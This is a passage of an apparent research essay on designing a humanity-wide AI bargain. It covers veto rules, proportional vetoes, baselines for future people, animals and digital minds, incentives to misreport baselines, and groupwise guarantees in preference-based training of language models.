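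Kosoy hoped that a more developed mathematical theory would exclude the running of other users' minds from what anyone can have preferences about. Almost any experience would then satisfy Ana's wish to observe Ben suffering, because she could interpret it however she liked. The other participant doubted that this would work if Ana referred to Ben indirectly, for example by asking for strong evidence that the person suffering is really him. Kosoy was cautiously optimistic but admitted that her theory had larger unsolved problems. A designer could instead forbid copying existing people without their consent. That would rule out an obvious simulation of Ben, but the designer would have to define how closely an experience may resemble someone before it counts as containing them.

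### Removing the wish that others suffer

After Cederborg persuaded him that a universal veto would probably block everything, Randall proposed a narrower change, which he called Coherent Extrapolation of Equanimous Volition. The AI would delete from each person's extrapolated preferences any wish for someone else to be worse off. For example, people could still want Dave to stop cracking his knuckles, but they couldn't want him to suffer. In a second version, the AI would leave the delegates' preferences alone and ignore these wishes only when deciding which options to rule out, so nobody could reject an option because it made Dave happier.

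In Randall's cake example, this would end the fanatic's resentment of the heretics' cakes, and everybody would get two. But it wouldn't remove an objection to the AI itself.

Cederborg made this reply about Bob, who wants to avoid being ruled by an unethical AI and doesn't need to want Dave to be unhappy. He added George, who thinks it would be nice, other things equal, if the AI put all heretics in whatever situation would cause George the most regret. George's demand doesn't mention the heretics' happiness, so a search for hostile wishes could miss it. Even a mild preference like his would give him a large advantage in parliamentary CEV if the treatment was bad enough.

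Randall had expected a similar objection, that someone might enjoy the sight of burning heretics without caring whether they suffer. He suggested that the AI could show this person an illusion. Cederborg answered that George and Bob care about what actually happens, so an illusion wouldn't satisfy them.

The table shows how the three proposals treat the same preferences. Kosoy's column covers only her first round, because all preferences count in the second.

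| Preference | Cederborg's rule | Kosoy's first round | Randall's deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob wants Dave to suffer | Counts only if Dave approves | No effect | Deleted |
| A stranger wants Dave to stop cracking his knuckles | Counts only if Dave approves or it is for his good | No effect | Counts |
| Bob wants no ruler that spares Dave | Depends on the meaning of "about Dave" | No effect, if punishing Dave would satisfy him | Counts |
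| Ben doesn't want to hear Ana's noise | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Intef wants the older temple rebuilt | Counts | Counts | Counts |

Cederborg argues that no list of forbidden motives can be complete, because people have too many different reasons for wanting bad things to happen to others. It is simpler to check whom a preference concerns than whether it is hostile, which favours his rule over Randall's. But none of the three rules removes the conflict between Intef and Ahmose over the temple stones, because their demands aren't about any person.

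### Removing people with extreme values

The designer could instead remove a few people from the bargain, as Kosoy considered when she first proposed bargaining from death. Another participant asked how the designer would decide whom to remove, and pointed out that there is more than one way to remove people who prevent agreement.

In Bob and Dave's case, removing Bob permits an AI that spares Dave, while removing Dave permits one that punishes him. Either removal restores agreement, so the designer can't choose between them just by identifying who blocks it.

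Removing as few people as possible means selecting the option that puts the fewest people below their baselines. That rule would punish Dave if a thousand people shared Bob's views, even though it sounds impartial.

If the designer excludes Bob altogether, Bob also loses protection against other people, including fanatics who consider him a heretic. If the designer only deletes or discounts Bob's wishes about Dave, Bob can still veto his own mistreatment. This is a good reason to try restricting preferences before excluding anyone.

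Kosoy later suggested applying a stronger version of her operator to extreme parties. It would rate each outcome as if other people's experiences and the unobservable facts about the world were arranged as the person would like, so only their own experiences would affect their position in the first round. The AI couldn't apply this version to everyone, because then nobody's preferences would determine those facts. Someone would still have to decide who counts as extreme, but a mistake would harm a person less than exclusion would.

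### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

In every proposal so far, one person's veto is as strong as a million people's. Voting theory has an alternative in which a group's power to block depends on its size. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) traces it to a procedure that the economist Dennis Mueller published in 1978. Each voter proposes an option, and the status quo is added to the list. Each voter in turn then removes the remaining option they like least, which leaves one option that no voter ranks last.

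Hervé Moulin, another economist, extended the idea to groups in 1981. If there are m options and n voters, a group of k voters can veto

⌈m × k / n⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The group blocks an option if all its members prefer every option outside some set of that size to it. The options that no group blocks form the proportional veto core.

Moulin proved that the core is never empty when the number of options is finite. The reason is easiest to see in Mueller's procedure, which has one more option than there are voters, so a group of k voters can veto k options. Suppose such a group could block the survivor. Then there would be a set of k options such that every member prefers everything outside it to the survivor. The set must include the survivor and the k options the members struck off, because each member struck off something they liked less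 than the survivor. That makes k + 1 options in a set of k, which is impossible, so no group can block the survivor.

Ianovski and Kondratev give the example of 100 people choosing between options a, b and c. Sixty rank them a, b, c, and forty rank them b, c, a. A majority vote selects a. Under the proportional veto, the forty can veto one option, so they can block a. The sixty can also veto only one, which isn't enough to block b, so b wins. If the minority had 33 members, it could block nothing, the majority of 67 could veto two options, and a would win.

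*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies the proportional veto to an AI that has to follow one policy on behalf of many people. It describes each policy by how often the AI would take each action in each situation. These descriptions form a geometric shape, and the size of any set of policies is the fraction of the shape's volume it occupies. Roughly, x percent of the people can veto x percent of the policies. Only people's rankings of the policies matter, so nobody gains power by exaggerating how much they care, and fanatics can't obtain concessions by wanting something more horrible.

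Hostile people can still do a lot of damage if good outcomes are rare. Suppose 1 percent of people rank everything in the reverse of everyone else's order. They can veto the 1 percent of policies that the others like best, and the others can veto the remaining 99 percent except for those right at the boundary. The AI ends up with a policy that most people consider better than 99 percent of the alternatives. But if only one policy in a thousand is any good, the hostile people have vetoed all the good ones.

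### Who decides what counts as one percent

A veto over a percentage of the options depends on how the designer counts them, and this is especially clear when the options are pieces of text, of which there are infinitely many. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, use the proportional veto to choose an AI-written statement that represents a group's common ground. They measure a set of statements by the probability that a particular language model, or some other source, would generate something in it. A group making up a fraction s of the voters blocks a statement if all its members prefer a set of statements with a total probability greater than

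1 − s + ε

where ε is a small allowance that makes blocking harder. With no allowance, 30 percent of the voters need to agree on more than 70 percent of the statements. With an allowance of 0.01, they need to agree on more than 71 percent.

Without this allowance, every option can be blocked when there are infinitely many, even if nobody disagrees. If the options are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and everyone prefers higher numbers, the whole population will block whichever option the AI chooses because they prefer the next one. With an allowance, the unblocked options always have a total probability of at least ε.

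The allowance also removes the veto of any group that makes up a fraction ε or less of the population, because no set can have a probability above 1. With eight billion people and an allowance of one in a million, groups of 8,000 or fewer have no veto. This stops a lone Bob from blocking an outcome, but it also leaves a lone Dave unprotected.

Chooi and colleagues tested several rules on 100 simulated voters and 100 statements about each of six political topics. The rules had data on only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. For each statement a rule chose, the researchers calculated the smallest allowance at which no group in the full population would block it. A rule based on the proportional veto needed an average allowance of at most 0.0014 on every topic. For the Schulze rule, a majoritarian voting method used in an earlier AI system for finding common ground, the averages ranged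 from 0.003 to 0.011. Choosing the statement that the most voters ranked first was much worse, with an average of 0.087 on abortion. The researchers also tested statements written by GPT. When all the voters were conservatives and GPT was given no information about them, its statements on abortion needed an average allowance of 0.28. These are good results for the proportional veto, but a language model supplied the voters' rankings and the outcomes affected no real people.

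The choice of source can determine how much protection a minority gets. Chooi and colleagues imagine that the source is a language model that writes a neutral summary 99 percent of the time and insults a minority the rest of the time. A minority making up slightly more than 1 percent of voters can then block all the insults. If the model insulted the minority half the time, the same people could block only the worst insults. The researchers say the designer should therefore choose a source that voters broadly accept.

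One source they suggest, and use in their experiment, is to pick a voter at random and have a language model write from that person's point of view. This would not protect the minority in Cederborg's voting example, where 51 percent of people mildly prefer to hurt the other 49 percent. If each side proposes only outcomes of the kind it prefers, harmful outcomes have a total probability of 51 percent. With a small enough allowance, the majority can block every harmless outcome. The minority can block most of the harmful outcomes but not the mildest, so the AI hurts them in one of the milder ways proposed.

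## Who gets a baseline

Every rule so far, including the proportional veto, starts from a list of people whose preferences count. If the designer leaves someone off the list, that person can't block anything, however badly the AI treats them. CEV's list contains every living human and nobody else, so it leaves out animals, people not yet born and any digital minds that developers may create.

### Three kinds of standing

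A party to the bargain can block outcomes below its baseline. Someone without a baseline may still be safe because the parties care about that person. The AI may also take someone's wishes into account without letting them block anything.

Suppose Ana and Ben are parties with baselines of 2, and the AI's choice also affects Cara.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Q | 5 | 6 | 3 |

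If neither party cares about Cara, the Nash solution is P, because the product of Ana's and Ben's gains is 16 for P and 12 for Q. If Ana adds a fraction c of Cara's utility to her own, Q is worth 5 + 3c to her, and the AI chooses Q only if c is more than a third. Cara's safety then depends on how much Ana cares about her. If Cara has her own baseline of 2, she blocks P even if Ana doesn't care about her at all.

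Consulting Cara helps her but doesn't guarantee her anything. Suppose the AI chooses, from the options that neither Ana nor Ben blocks, the one with the highest total for all three people. Q beats P by 14 to 12. But if P were worth 9 to Ben, P would win by 15 to 14, and Cara would get nothing even though the AI had counted her wishes in full.

Philosophers have discussed a position like Cara's in work on severe cognitive disability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes accounts on which some people have full moral status by "courtesy" or by "proxy", rather than because of their own attributes. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a less secure position, that of Emma, an AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. Her makers sometimes promote her well-being when this benefits them, but she can't vote, own property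 or sign a contract on her own, and they don't let her develop political views.

### People alive at the launch

Kosoy would give a baseline only to people who are alive when the AI is launched. Her reasons were that the AI can reliably identify only people who exist, and that its makers need consent only from existing people to launch it. She added that the AI will treat future people well if existing people want it to, because that wish is part of existing people's utility functions.

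The difficulty of identifying people is a good reason not to give a baseline to someone who might be born in 2150. But a child born the day after the launch is then as easy to identify as one born the day before. The difficulty is therefore a reason to make future people wait until they are born, but not to exclude them permanently. It is also not a reason to exclude a whale that is alive at the launch.

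The need for consent excludes the whale, which can't stop anyone from launching an AI, but it excludes many humans too, such as newborn babies and members of uncontacted tribes. Applied consistently, it would also favour the powerful. A commenter on the Arbital page about CEV argued that if the aim is to prevent a fight over AI, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Giving everyone equal weight would instead take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator. In the commenter's example of rival proposals, Carol, who is rich, wants the weights to follow people's current influence, Dennis wants to include every human who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations.

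Yudkowsky argues for "everyone alive now" because it is a Schelling point, an obvious option that people can converge on. He would include babies and uncontacted tribes because ignoring the wishes of powerless living people seems unkind, and because they will live in the future that the AI creates. He would leave out the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, unless the living would want to include them once their values were extrapolated. However, animals are also powerless, and many will live in that future too.

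Yudkowsky gives two further arguments against including mammals. If it is a mistake to think mammals matter morally, including them would make the mistake permanent, whereas humans' extrapolated volitions can include them later if that turns out to be right. Mammals' own extrapolated volitions might also be horrible, for example if they chose a world where some animals ruled as emperors over others that suffered. But he recognizes that both arguments would equally allow an AI's builders to extrapolate only themselves. His case for drawing the line at living humans therefore depends mainly on what people could agree to, which is important in practice but doesn't settle what anyone owes to animals.

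### Why the people inside resist newcomers

People who already have a baseline can lose a lot when others get one. Suppose ten parties, each with a baseline of 5, share a total of 100. Each gets 10, which is its baseline plus a tenth of the remaining 50. If ten more parties join with the same baseline, the baselines add up to the whole 100 and everyone gets 5. An eleventh newcomer would make the guarantees impossible to satisfy.

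The incumbents are still at their original baselines after ten newcomers join, so they can't block the change. But if the designer treats the 10 that each incumbent already has as a new baseline, those baselines use up the entire 100, and any incumbent can keep out even a single newcomer who needs 5.

| Terms for ten newcomers | Each incumbent's share | Each newcomer's share |
|---|---|---|
| No admission | 10 | 0 |
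| Baselines of 5 for everyone | 5 | 5 |
| Baselines of 5 for incumbents and 0 for newcomers | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Baselines of 10 for incumbents and 0 for newcomers | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, the newcomers are formally parties to the bargain but get nothing from it.

Incumbents have no reason to object to newcomers who bring enough with them. If n incumbents share a total of C equally and each of m newcomers adds g to it, everyone's share becomes (C + mg) / (n + m). This is at least as large as the incumbents' original share when

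g ≥ C / n

In the example, a newcomer has to add at least 10, which is what each incumbent already has. Someone who adds 9 makes every incumbent slightly poorer, even though 9 more than covers the newcomer's own baseline.

*The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* starts from the opposite principle, that everybody must contribute if supporting an additional person requires sacrifices. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies this principle along with efficiency, equal treatment, continuity and independence from how people's utilities are scaled.

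Under the Nash solution, adding a person can help one existing member and hurt another. Suppose Ana and Ben have baselines of 0 and can choose between utilities of (3, 3) and (4, 2). The products are 9 and 8, so the Nash solution picks the first option and each gets 3. Cara then joins them, also with a baseline of 0, and supporting her lowers Ana's and Ben's utilities by 0.5 each under either option. The options are now (2.5, 2.5, 1) and (3.5, 1.5, 2), with products of 6.25 and 10.5, so the solution switches to the second. Ana's utility rises to 3.5 and Ben's falls to 1.5 because Cara does better under the option Ana prefers, so Ben would veto Cara's inclusion if he could.

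### People who do not exist yet

If a person's baseline is the utility they would have in a world without the AI, it is undefined rather than zero for anyone who would never be born in that world. This is likely true of almost everyone born long after the AI's launch, because a powerful AI would affect who meets whom and when they have children.

A designer could assign never existing a value of 0. Future people could then block only lives worse than never existing, which is very weak protection. The designer could instead guarantee a decent standard of living, but only to people who are born. If never being born also counted as falling below the baseline, every possible child could block every future without that child. For example, Ana could have her next baby with Ben or with Carl, but not both, so the AI couldn't satisfy both possible babies.

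When the number of people isn't fixed, the Nash solution also depends on the units used to measure utility. Suppose one plan gives two people gains of 4 each, and another creates a third person and gives all three a gain of 3. The products of the gains are 16 and 27, so the Nash solution picks the plan with three people. If we halve everyone's utilities, the products become 4 and 3.375, and it picks the plan with two. Rescaling makes no difference when the population is fixed, but a designer who lets the population vary needs an absolute unit of welfare.

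Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a proposal to extend CEV to all sentient beings, avoids having to predict who will exist. At each moment, the AI acts on the extrapolated volitions of the beings then alive, and it adds new beings as they appear. The paper considers having the AI satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, but rejects this because the AI could create enormous numbers of minds that are very easy to please. Under the preferred version, existing beings in effect decide which minds to create, knowing that the new minds will then have a say.

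Some existing people may not want to share power with newcomers. A participant in the discussion of Kosoy's proposal imagined a case in which 90 percent of people would like to repeat the bargaining as new people appear, with the newcomers as full parties, while the other 10 percent would agree only if they kept their own bargaining power each time. The participant feared that the 10 percent would eventually dominate.

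This would happen if some people in every generation refused to pass on their power. Suppose a tenth of those who receive power in each round keep it permanently and the rest pass theirs on. After one round, 90 percent of the power is still open to newcomers, and after two rounds, 81 percent. After seven rounds it is less than half, and after 22, less than a tenth. The people who want to share can't prevent this by threatening to abandon the talks, because a breakdown wouldn't give future people any power either.

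Kosoy replied that the first bargain settles everything, so the 10 percent would keep their 10 percent forever but wouldn't gain more. She wanted their consent, thought this was acceptable in return, and doubted that any alternative would avoid even bigger problems. The other participant largely came to agree. If there were a better way to include future people, the first bargain ought to lead to it, and if the 10 percent wouldn't endorse it, building it in beforehand would lose their consent.

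Kosoy's reply is reasonable if the aim is an agreement among people alive today. But it measures the harm of excluding future people by how much existing people mind, so it can't be used to answer a complaint from someone born later. The 10 percent also get some of their power to block a plan that includes newcomers from the choice of baseline. Any one of them can block it if the baseline is the power they already have, but if the baseline is everyone's death, they can't strictly block it unless they would rather die than share.

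### Infants, disabled people and animals

When an AI calculates the bargain, it can include infants because nobody has to negotiate in person. It only needs a measure of how well an infant's life is going and a level below which that measure must not fall. Many theories of justice, however, leave out those who can't bargain, because they treat justice as a deal from which all the participants expect to gain.

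Nussbaum (2004) criticizes these theories in *Beyond the Social Contract*, partly through the example of Sesha, a young woman with cerebral palsy and severe mental disabilities. Sesha loves music and hugs her parents, but she will always need others to wash, dress and feed her. People looking for a profitable deal have no reason to include someone who needs expensive care and produces little. Gauthier accepted this consequence. Nussbaum reports that he held that people who lower a society's average level of well-being are not party to the moral relationships his theory supports. The admission example has the same cutoff, since a newcomer who adds less than the average lowers everyone's share.

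Rawls assumed that citizens are "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life", and postponed the care of people who aren't, leaving it to lawmakers once the basic institutions are in place. Nussbaum objects that dependence is part of ordinary life, since everyone begins as a child, many people become frail in old age, and illness or injury can make anybody dependent for a while.

She traces the mistake to two questions that contract theories treat as one, "Who frames the principles?" and "For whom are the principles framed?" An AI's designer can answer them separately. Competent adults could settle the terms of the bargain, but Sesha and every infant would have baselines that the adults couldn't bargain away.

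Animals are harder to fit into a contract because people have so much power over them. Nussbaum considers a bargain between humans and animals fanciful, since humans who want protection from wild animals can simply kill them. Rawls thought we owe animals "compassion and humanity" but not justice, so in a bargain their protection would depend on the parties' concern for them. Nussbaum replies that cruelty wrongs the animal itself, which is entitled not to suffer it, and this view comes much closer to giving the animal a baseline.

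Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition makes a similar case by comparing CEV with a version that extrapolates only men, or only the head of the company that builds the AI. Women might do well under the men-only version if reflection made men considerate enough, but few people would accept the risk. The paper argues that the risk is greater for animals, because people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves, and farming already causes animals immense suffering for very little benefit. It argues for including any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

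Yudkowsky's worry about strange animal preferences still needs an answer. In another discussion of CEV, a commenter asked whether anyone would prefer a version based half on humans and half on spiders, which seem to want a future full of prey dissolving in their webs. The proposal's author argues that the prey would be included too, and that their desire not to suffer would outweigh what the predators want. This works if the AI weighs preferences against each other, but not if everyone has a veto. A single spider that rejected every future without prey could then block all of those futures, regardless of how many prey animals objected.

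A safer design would limit an animal's baseline to its own welfare. The spider could then block its own starvation, but it couldn't insist on live prey if the AI offered it other food that suited it just as well.

The level of the baseline matters as much as having one. If a battery hen's baseline is its life without the AI, the hen can block only outcomes worse than living in a cage. If the hen is entitled to a decent life, it can block the cage too, and people who want cheap eggs have to get them some other way.

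By the proposal's own account, trying to include all sentient beings could backfire. An AI that valued digital minds might create vast numbers of them and then fail to notice that they were suffering. Campaigning to include animals could also provoke so much opposition that they ended up worse off than under ordinary CEV.

### Minds that can be copied

Digital minds are computer systems that might plausibly have welfare or rights. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), they are still largely hypothetical, and what it takes to have welfare or rights is controversial. If they come to exist, a designer who wants to give them baselines will first have to count them.

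*Artificial Persons* (2026) points out that "one person, one vote" assumes that people are separate and easy to count. If an AI system can copy itself at will and merge with its copies, it may be unclear how many persons it contains. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) adds complications such as minds that move between computers, lose their memories or lie dormant between periods of activity.

Miscounting the parties could make it impossible to meet everyone's baseline. Suppose four parties, each with a baseline of 20, share 100 equally, so each gets 25. One of them, Dana, is a digital mind. If she makes a copy of herself and it gets its own baseline, the five baselines add up to 100 and everyone gets exactly 20. If she makes a second copy that also gets a baseline, they add up to 120 and the AI can't satisfy them all.

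Even if copies must share one baseline, Dana can still gain by copying herself. Suppose each of the four parties has a baseline of 10 and again gets 25. Dana makes one copy and gives it half of her baseline. The baselines still add up to 40, but the AI now divides the remaining 60 among five parties instead of four. Dana and her copy each get 5 + 12 = 17, or 34 together, while the other three parties each get 22 instead of 25.

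*New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation* (Thomson, 2012) studies the same trick in an exchange economy. Someone gives part of their goods to an outsider who has none, both of them trade, and the outsider then gives the first person whatever they got. The first person can end up better off than if they had traded alone, even in a competitive market. To prevent this, the designer of a bargain has to make Dana and her copies share one place in it as well as one baseline. But if a thousand copies then lead separate lives, each has only a thousandth of a person's protection, even though each may be able to suffer as much as the original.

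Copying has a different effect when a party cares about the state of the world rather than its own share. Two identical Bobs block the same outcomes as one, so the extra veto changes nothing. But the Nash solution would count Bob's gain twice in the product, giving him more influence over the choice among outcomes that nobody blocks. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would ignore the duplicate. Under a proportional veto, enough copies would let Bob block outcomes he couldn't block alone.

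*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers the prospect that mass production could create digital minds with superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. A developer could also choose what these minds want. *Futures with Digital Minds* notes that companies may train digital minds not to claim rights or experiences, and that some may not care about being switched off. A mind trained to accept anything would never use its veto. A developer could also train a million minds to object to a competitor's plans. Kosoy's rule prevents such manipulation after the launch, which may be a better argument for it than either of the reasons she gave. But if digital minds already counted as people, the rule would encourage developers to create as many as possible before the launch.

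Humans may eventually need protection from the reasoning that excludes Sesha. Rawls assumed that nobody in a society is powerful enough to dominate everyone else, and *Artificial Persons* argues that such assumptions would fail in a society that included artificial persons. If digital minds produced far more than humans, humans would be the ones who lowered the average. Digital minds interested only in a profitable deal would then have no reason to give humans a baseline.

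### Nations, families and other groups

The designer could also give baselines to groups. Replacing individuals with groups changes how much people get, even if nobody's guarantee changes. Suppose four people, each with a baseline of 10, share 100 and get 25 each. If two of them bargain as a single party with a baseline of 20, three parties split the 60 left after the baselines equally. The pair gets 40, or 20 each, and the two outsiders get 30 each.

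Chae and Heidhues's *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox* shows that forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nothing happens unless everyone agrees, but can in other situations. If the parties were nations instead of people, each nation would get an equal share of the remainder. A citizen of a country with ten thousand people would then get a hundred thousand times as much of the remainder as a citizen of a country with a billion.

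Giving groups as well as individuals a baseline could protect things that individual vetoes miss. Suppose an AI compensates every living speaker of a small language for giving it up. No speaker falls below their baseline, but the language dies, and descendants who might have valued it have no veto. A baseline for the community would block this, but it would also let the community's leaders stop members from accepting a deal they wanted.

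Each member of a group needs their own baseline, even if the group has one. Nussbaum writes that even without state persecution, millions of girls die of neglect because their parents don't want another daughter. If the family's baseline were the only one, the parents could be above it while the girl starved. Similarly, she values national sovereignty but says nations can use it to shield the mistreatment of women from criticism.

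When both individuals and groups have baselines, more outcomes are blocked, and a person who belongs to several groups has several chances to block the same plan. A designer could limit the groups' influence by giving them baselines but leaving them out of the product of gains. Only individuals' gains would then affect how the remainder is divided.

### Fanatics and a promise to everyone

A designer who ignores Bob's wishes about Dave can't promise that nobody will end up worse off by their own values. But the designer can still promise everyone, including Bob, that the AI won't make their own lives worse than a stated level. This separates Nussbaum's two questions, because the rules are still for Bob too, even if he has less say over what they are.

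Yudkowsky proposed a procedure that would take away more of Bob's say. He was worried that 90 percent of humanity might, even after extrapolation, endorse a world in which it was acceptable to create artificial people and hurt them. On the Arbital page, he suggests the following safeguard:

1. The AI works out what everyone's extrapolated volitions favour. The extrapolated volitions of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, then accept or reject the result.
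2. If they reject it, the AI tries again without any extrapolated decision process that, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's volitions and welfare.
3. The contributors' volitions accept or reject the new result. If they reject this too, the AI shuts down safely.

Yudkowsky calls this poetic justice. Someone who would ignore everyone else if they had the power can hardly complain when others leave them out.

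That is a good answer to a fanatic who demands a say, but it doesn't justify taking away the fanatic's protection. The test concerns what people would do with unchecked power, which most of them will never have. A spider would presumably fail it, and so might an infant whom the AI had extrapolated badly, although neither has wronged anybody. A designer who uses the test should apply it only to people's influence over others, and leave the guaranteed baseline for their own lives in place.

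The procedure also gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has. Yudkowsky limits it to a yes or no, and would have the AI ignore any hope the contributors have that rejecting the result would get them one they liked better. But if the contributors were happy to hurt artificial people, they would accept the first result and the AI would never apply the test. The artificial people have no baseline at any stage, so their safety depends on how much the contributors care about them, just as Cara's depended on Ana.

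## Measuring baselines and using them in training

Once a designer has decided who gets a baseline, the AI still has to find out each party's utility at that baseline. If the baseline is everyone's death, for example, the AI has to know which lives Ana would consider worse than that. Ana knows this best, but she has a reason to exaggerate how good the baseline is for her, because a higher baseline blocks more of the outcomes she dislikes and usually gets her a larger share of what is left.

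### Why parties would overstate their baselines

Kosoy saw this problem in her own proposal for a bargain among all of an AI's users. She suggested giving each user an AI lawyer that would argue for them as well as possible. Users would have no reason to lie to their own lawyers, and those who were skilled negotiators would have no advantage. But she conceded that the result would not be the true bargaining solution.

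Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, replied that each lawyer has the same incentive to lie as its client. A lawyer can claim that its client would rather see everyone die than accept some tolerable outcome, which removes that outcome from the permitted set and may get the client something better. If the lawyers' exaggerations together rule out every outcome, everyone dies. Each lawyer considers only the risk to its own client, so Dai concluded that the probability of this result can't be zero. He compared it to an AI race, in which each developer ignores the danger its haste creates for other people.

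To see the trade-off, suppose Ana and Ben share a total of 100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. The AI gives each of them their claimed baseline plus half of the remainder. If Ana claims a and Ben claims b, she gets 50 + (a − b)/2, provided the claims add up to no more than 100. Suppose she thinks Ben is equally likely to claim any amount from 0 to 100. Her expected share is then

(100 − a)(100 + 3a) / 400

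If she truthfully claims 0, she gets 25 on average. Her best claim is 33.3, which raises her average to 33.3, even though it creates a one-in-three chance that they both get nothing.

Dai added that lawyers would lie more if they knew that a breakdown would lead to something better than death. In the example, if Ana would actually have 10 after a breakdown, her best claim rises to 40, and the risk of no agreement rises to 40%.

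The risk comes from uncertainty about what the other side will claim. If Ana and Ben each know that the other will claim exactly 50, neither gains by claiming more or less, and they always agree. Dai's conclusion is therefore too strong as a general rule, but millions of lawyers are unlikely to predict one another's claims so exactly. They would also be more tempted to raise their claims, because in a large population a party keeps almost all of any increase in its baseline.

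### A theorem about private baselines

A different bargaining rule might give people an incentive to be honest. Van Damme and Lang (2022), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, investigated whether such a rule exists for two people. In their model, Ana and Ben both know what every agreement is worth to each of them, but each knows only their own utility from disagreement. They also know that some agreement is better for both of them than disagreement. Each person reports their disagreement utility, and the rule then selects an outcome, possibly by lottery.

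Their main theorem covers cases where one person's gain always reduces the other's utility at the same rate, as in dividing a sum of money, and where every combination of the possible baselines has some chance of occurring. If a rule always reaches an efficient agreement, and each person does best by being honest when the other is honest, then neither person's expected utility can depend on their own baseline.

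Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 100, and each has a baseline of either 10 or 40. If Ana's is 40 and Ben's is 10, the Nash solution gives her 65. Under an efficient rule, which always produces an agreement, Ana never ends up at her baseline, so its true value has no effect on what she receives. If claiming 40 brings her more on average, she will claim 40 even when her true baseline is 10. An efficient rule therefore has to give her the same average share for either claim. It could always give each person 50, which satisfies every possible baseline without asking either person for theirs.

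This reasoning works for any number of parties when the baselines are statistically independent. The result is harder to prove when a high baseline for Ana makes a low one for Ben likely, because Ben then has some reason to believe her, but Van Damme and Lang prove that it still holds. Since the shares always add up to 100, choosing what to report is a game in which one person's gain is the other's loss. Each person can secure a certain average amount whatever their baseline, and the two amounts also add up to 100. If Ana got more than her amount when her baseline was high, Ben would get less than his on average, and he could prevent that by reporting differently.

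Under these conditions, a private baseline can give someone leverage only if the designer gives up efficiency or honesty. Using baselines only as floors has the same problem, because someone who would otherwise get 50 can claim a floor of 60.

Sometimes the rule can't give both people at least their baselines. Suppose each person's baseline is either 10 or 60, and they never both have 60. When Ana's baseline is 60, her expected share must be at least 60. Since her expected share can't depend on her baseline, it must also be at least 60 when her baseline is 10. The same is true of Ben, so together they would need at least 120, which is more than there is to divide. So no rule can give both people at least their baselines, make honest reporting in each person's interest, and choose an efficient agreement whatever the two people report.

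A designer could get round this by threatening to leave both people without an agreement if they both claim 60, since one of them must be lying. If Ben is likely enough to have a baseline of 60, Ana won't risk a false claim. But the AI would have to be prepared to carry out the threat, and no sensible designer would allow that if disagreement meant everyone's death.

The egalitarian solution makes it easy to predict who loses when a baseline is raised, but it does especially badly when baselines are private. If those baselines are independent and two people are dividing a surplus, a rule that gives both the same expected gain must leave them without an agreement, except possibly when both baselines are as low as they can be.

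The theorem has limits. An efficient rule can sometimes respond to two people's baselines if the trade-off between them isn't a straight line and each person has at least three possible baselines. It can also do so with three people whose baselines are correlated, so an AI that serves billions might learn something about Ana's baseline from other people's answers. But the model also makes the problem look easier than it is, because it assumes that everyone already knows what each agreement is worth to everyone else.

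### Finding out without asking

Kosoy agreed that the lawyers weren't a satisfactory solution and suggested several others. The table lists them and what each would need to work.

| Suggestion | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Use a weaker AI to make digital copies of people's minds, and let the main AI inspect them | The weaker AI can do this, and a mind's workings reveal its values |
| Use a weaker AI to build perfect lie detectors | People haven't deceived themselves about what they want |
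| Learn from data about how people behaved before they had a reason to mislead the AI | The old data contain enough information |
| Start the AI with beliefs about human values that exclude blatant lies | The designer can distinguish a lie from an unusual value |
| Invent a better bargaining procedure | One exists that doesn't depend on money |

The first three would let the AI check or ignore what people claim, so the theorem would no longer apply. Old data are the easiest to get, but they probably contain little about the choices that matter most here, because few people have had to choose between a hard life and the death of everyone. Excluding blatant lies would leave the smaller ones and could lead the AI to disbelieve someone who really prefers extinction.

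Kosoy noted that most known procedures for encouraging honesty rely on payments, which don't seem to suit a bargain over the whole future. Payments also wouldn't be enough in the simplest case, since Van Damme and Lang show that when two people are dividing a surplus and can pay each other, an efficient rule can't respond to private baselines.

### What training on preferences guarantees

Developers who train today's language models on people's preferences mostly avoid these difficulties by not asking about baselines. They collect comparisons between pairs of answers and train the model to give the kind people prefer. The nearest thing to a fallback is the model before this training, because developers usually limit how far the new model can move from it. This limits how much the answers change, but the change can still make some people worse off.

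In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested learning methods using ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They looked at six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. Each method was trained on one simulated comparison per person and had to choose which coffees to serve. Methods that used the same lottery to choose everyone's coffee raised average welfare above that of a uniformly random choice, but left several groups worse off than the random choice would have. If the random choice had been the baseline, those groups could have vetoed the training.

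Their own method can serve people differently depending on which groups they belong to. It compares each group's average utility with what the group would get from the single lottery that suits it best, within the permitted distance from the starting model. The table gives the best possible average divided by the actual one for the group that did worst. A result of 1 means the group did as well as it would have with its own best lottery, and higher numbers are worse. In the second study, a language model played people of different ages and backgrounds and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue.

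| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Different lotteries for different groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same lottery for everyone, new algorithm | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Same lottery for everyone, existing algorithm | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Uniformly random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Brodkey and colleagues also prove a guarantee for every group at once. As the number of comparisons grows, the ratio for each group comes down to at most

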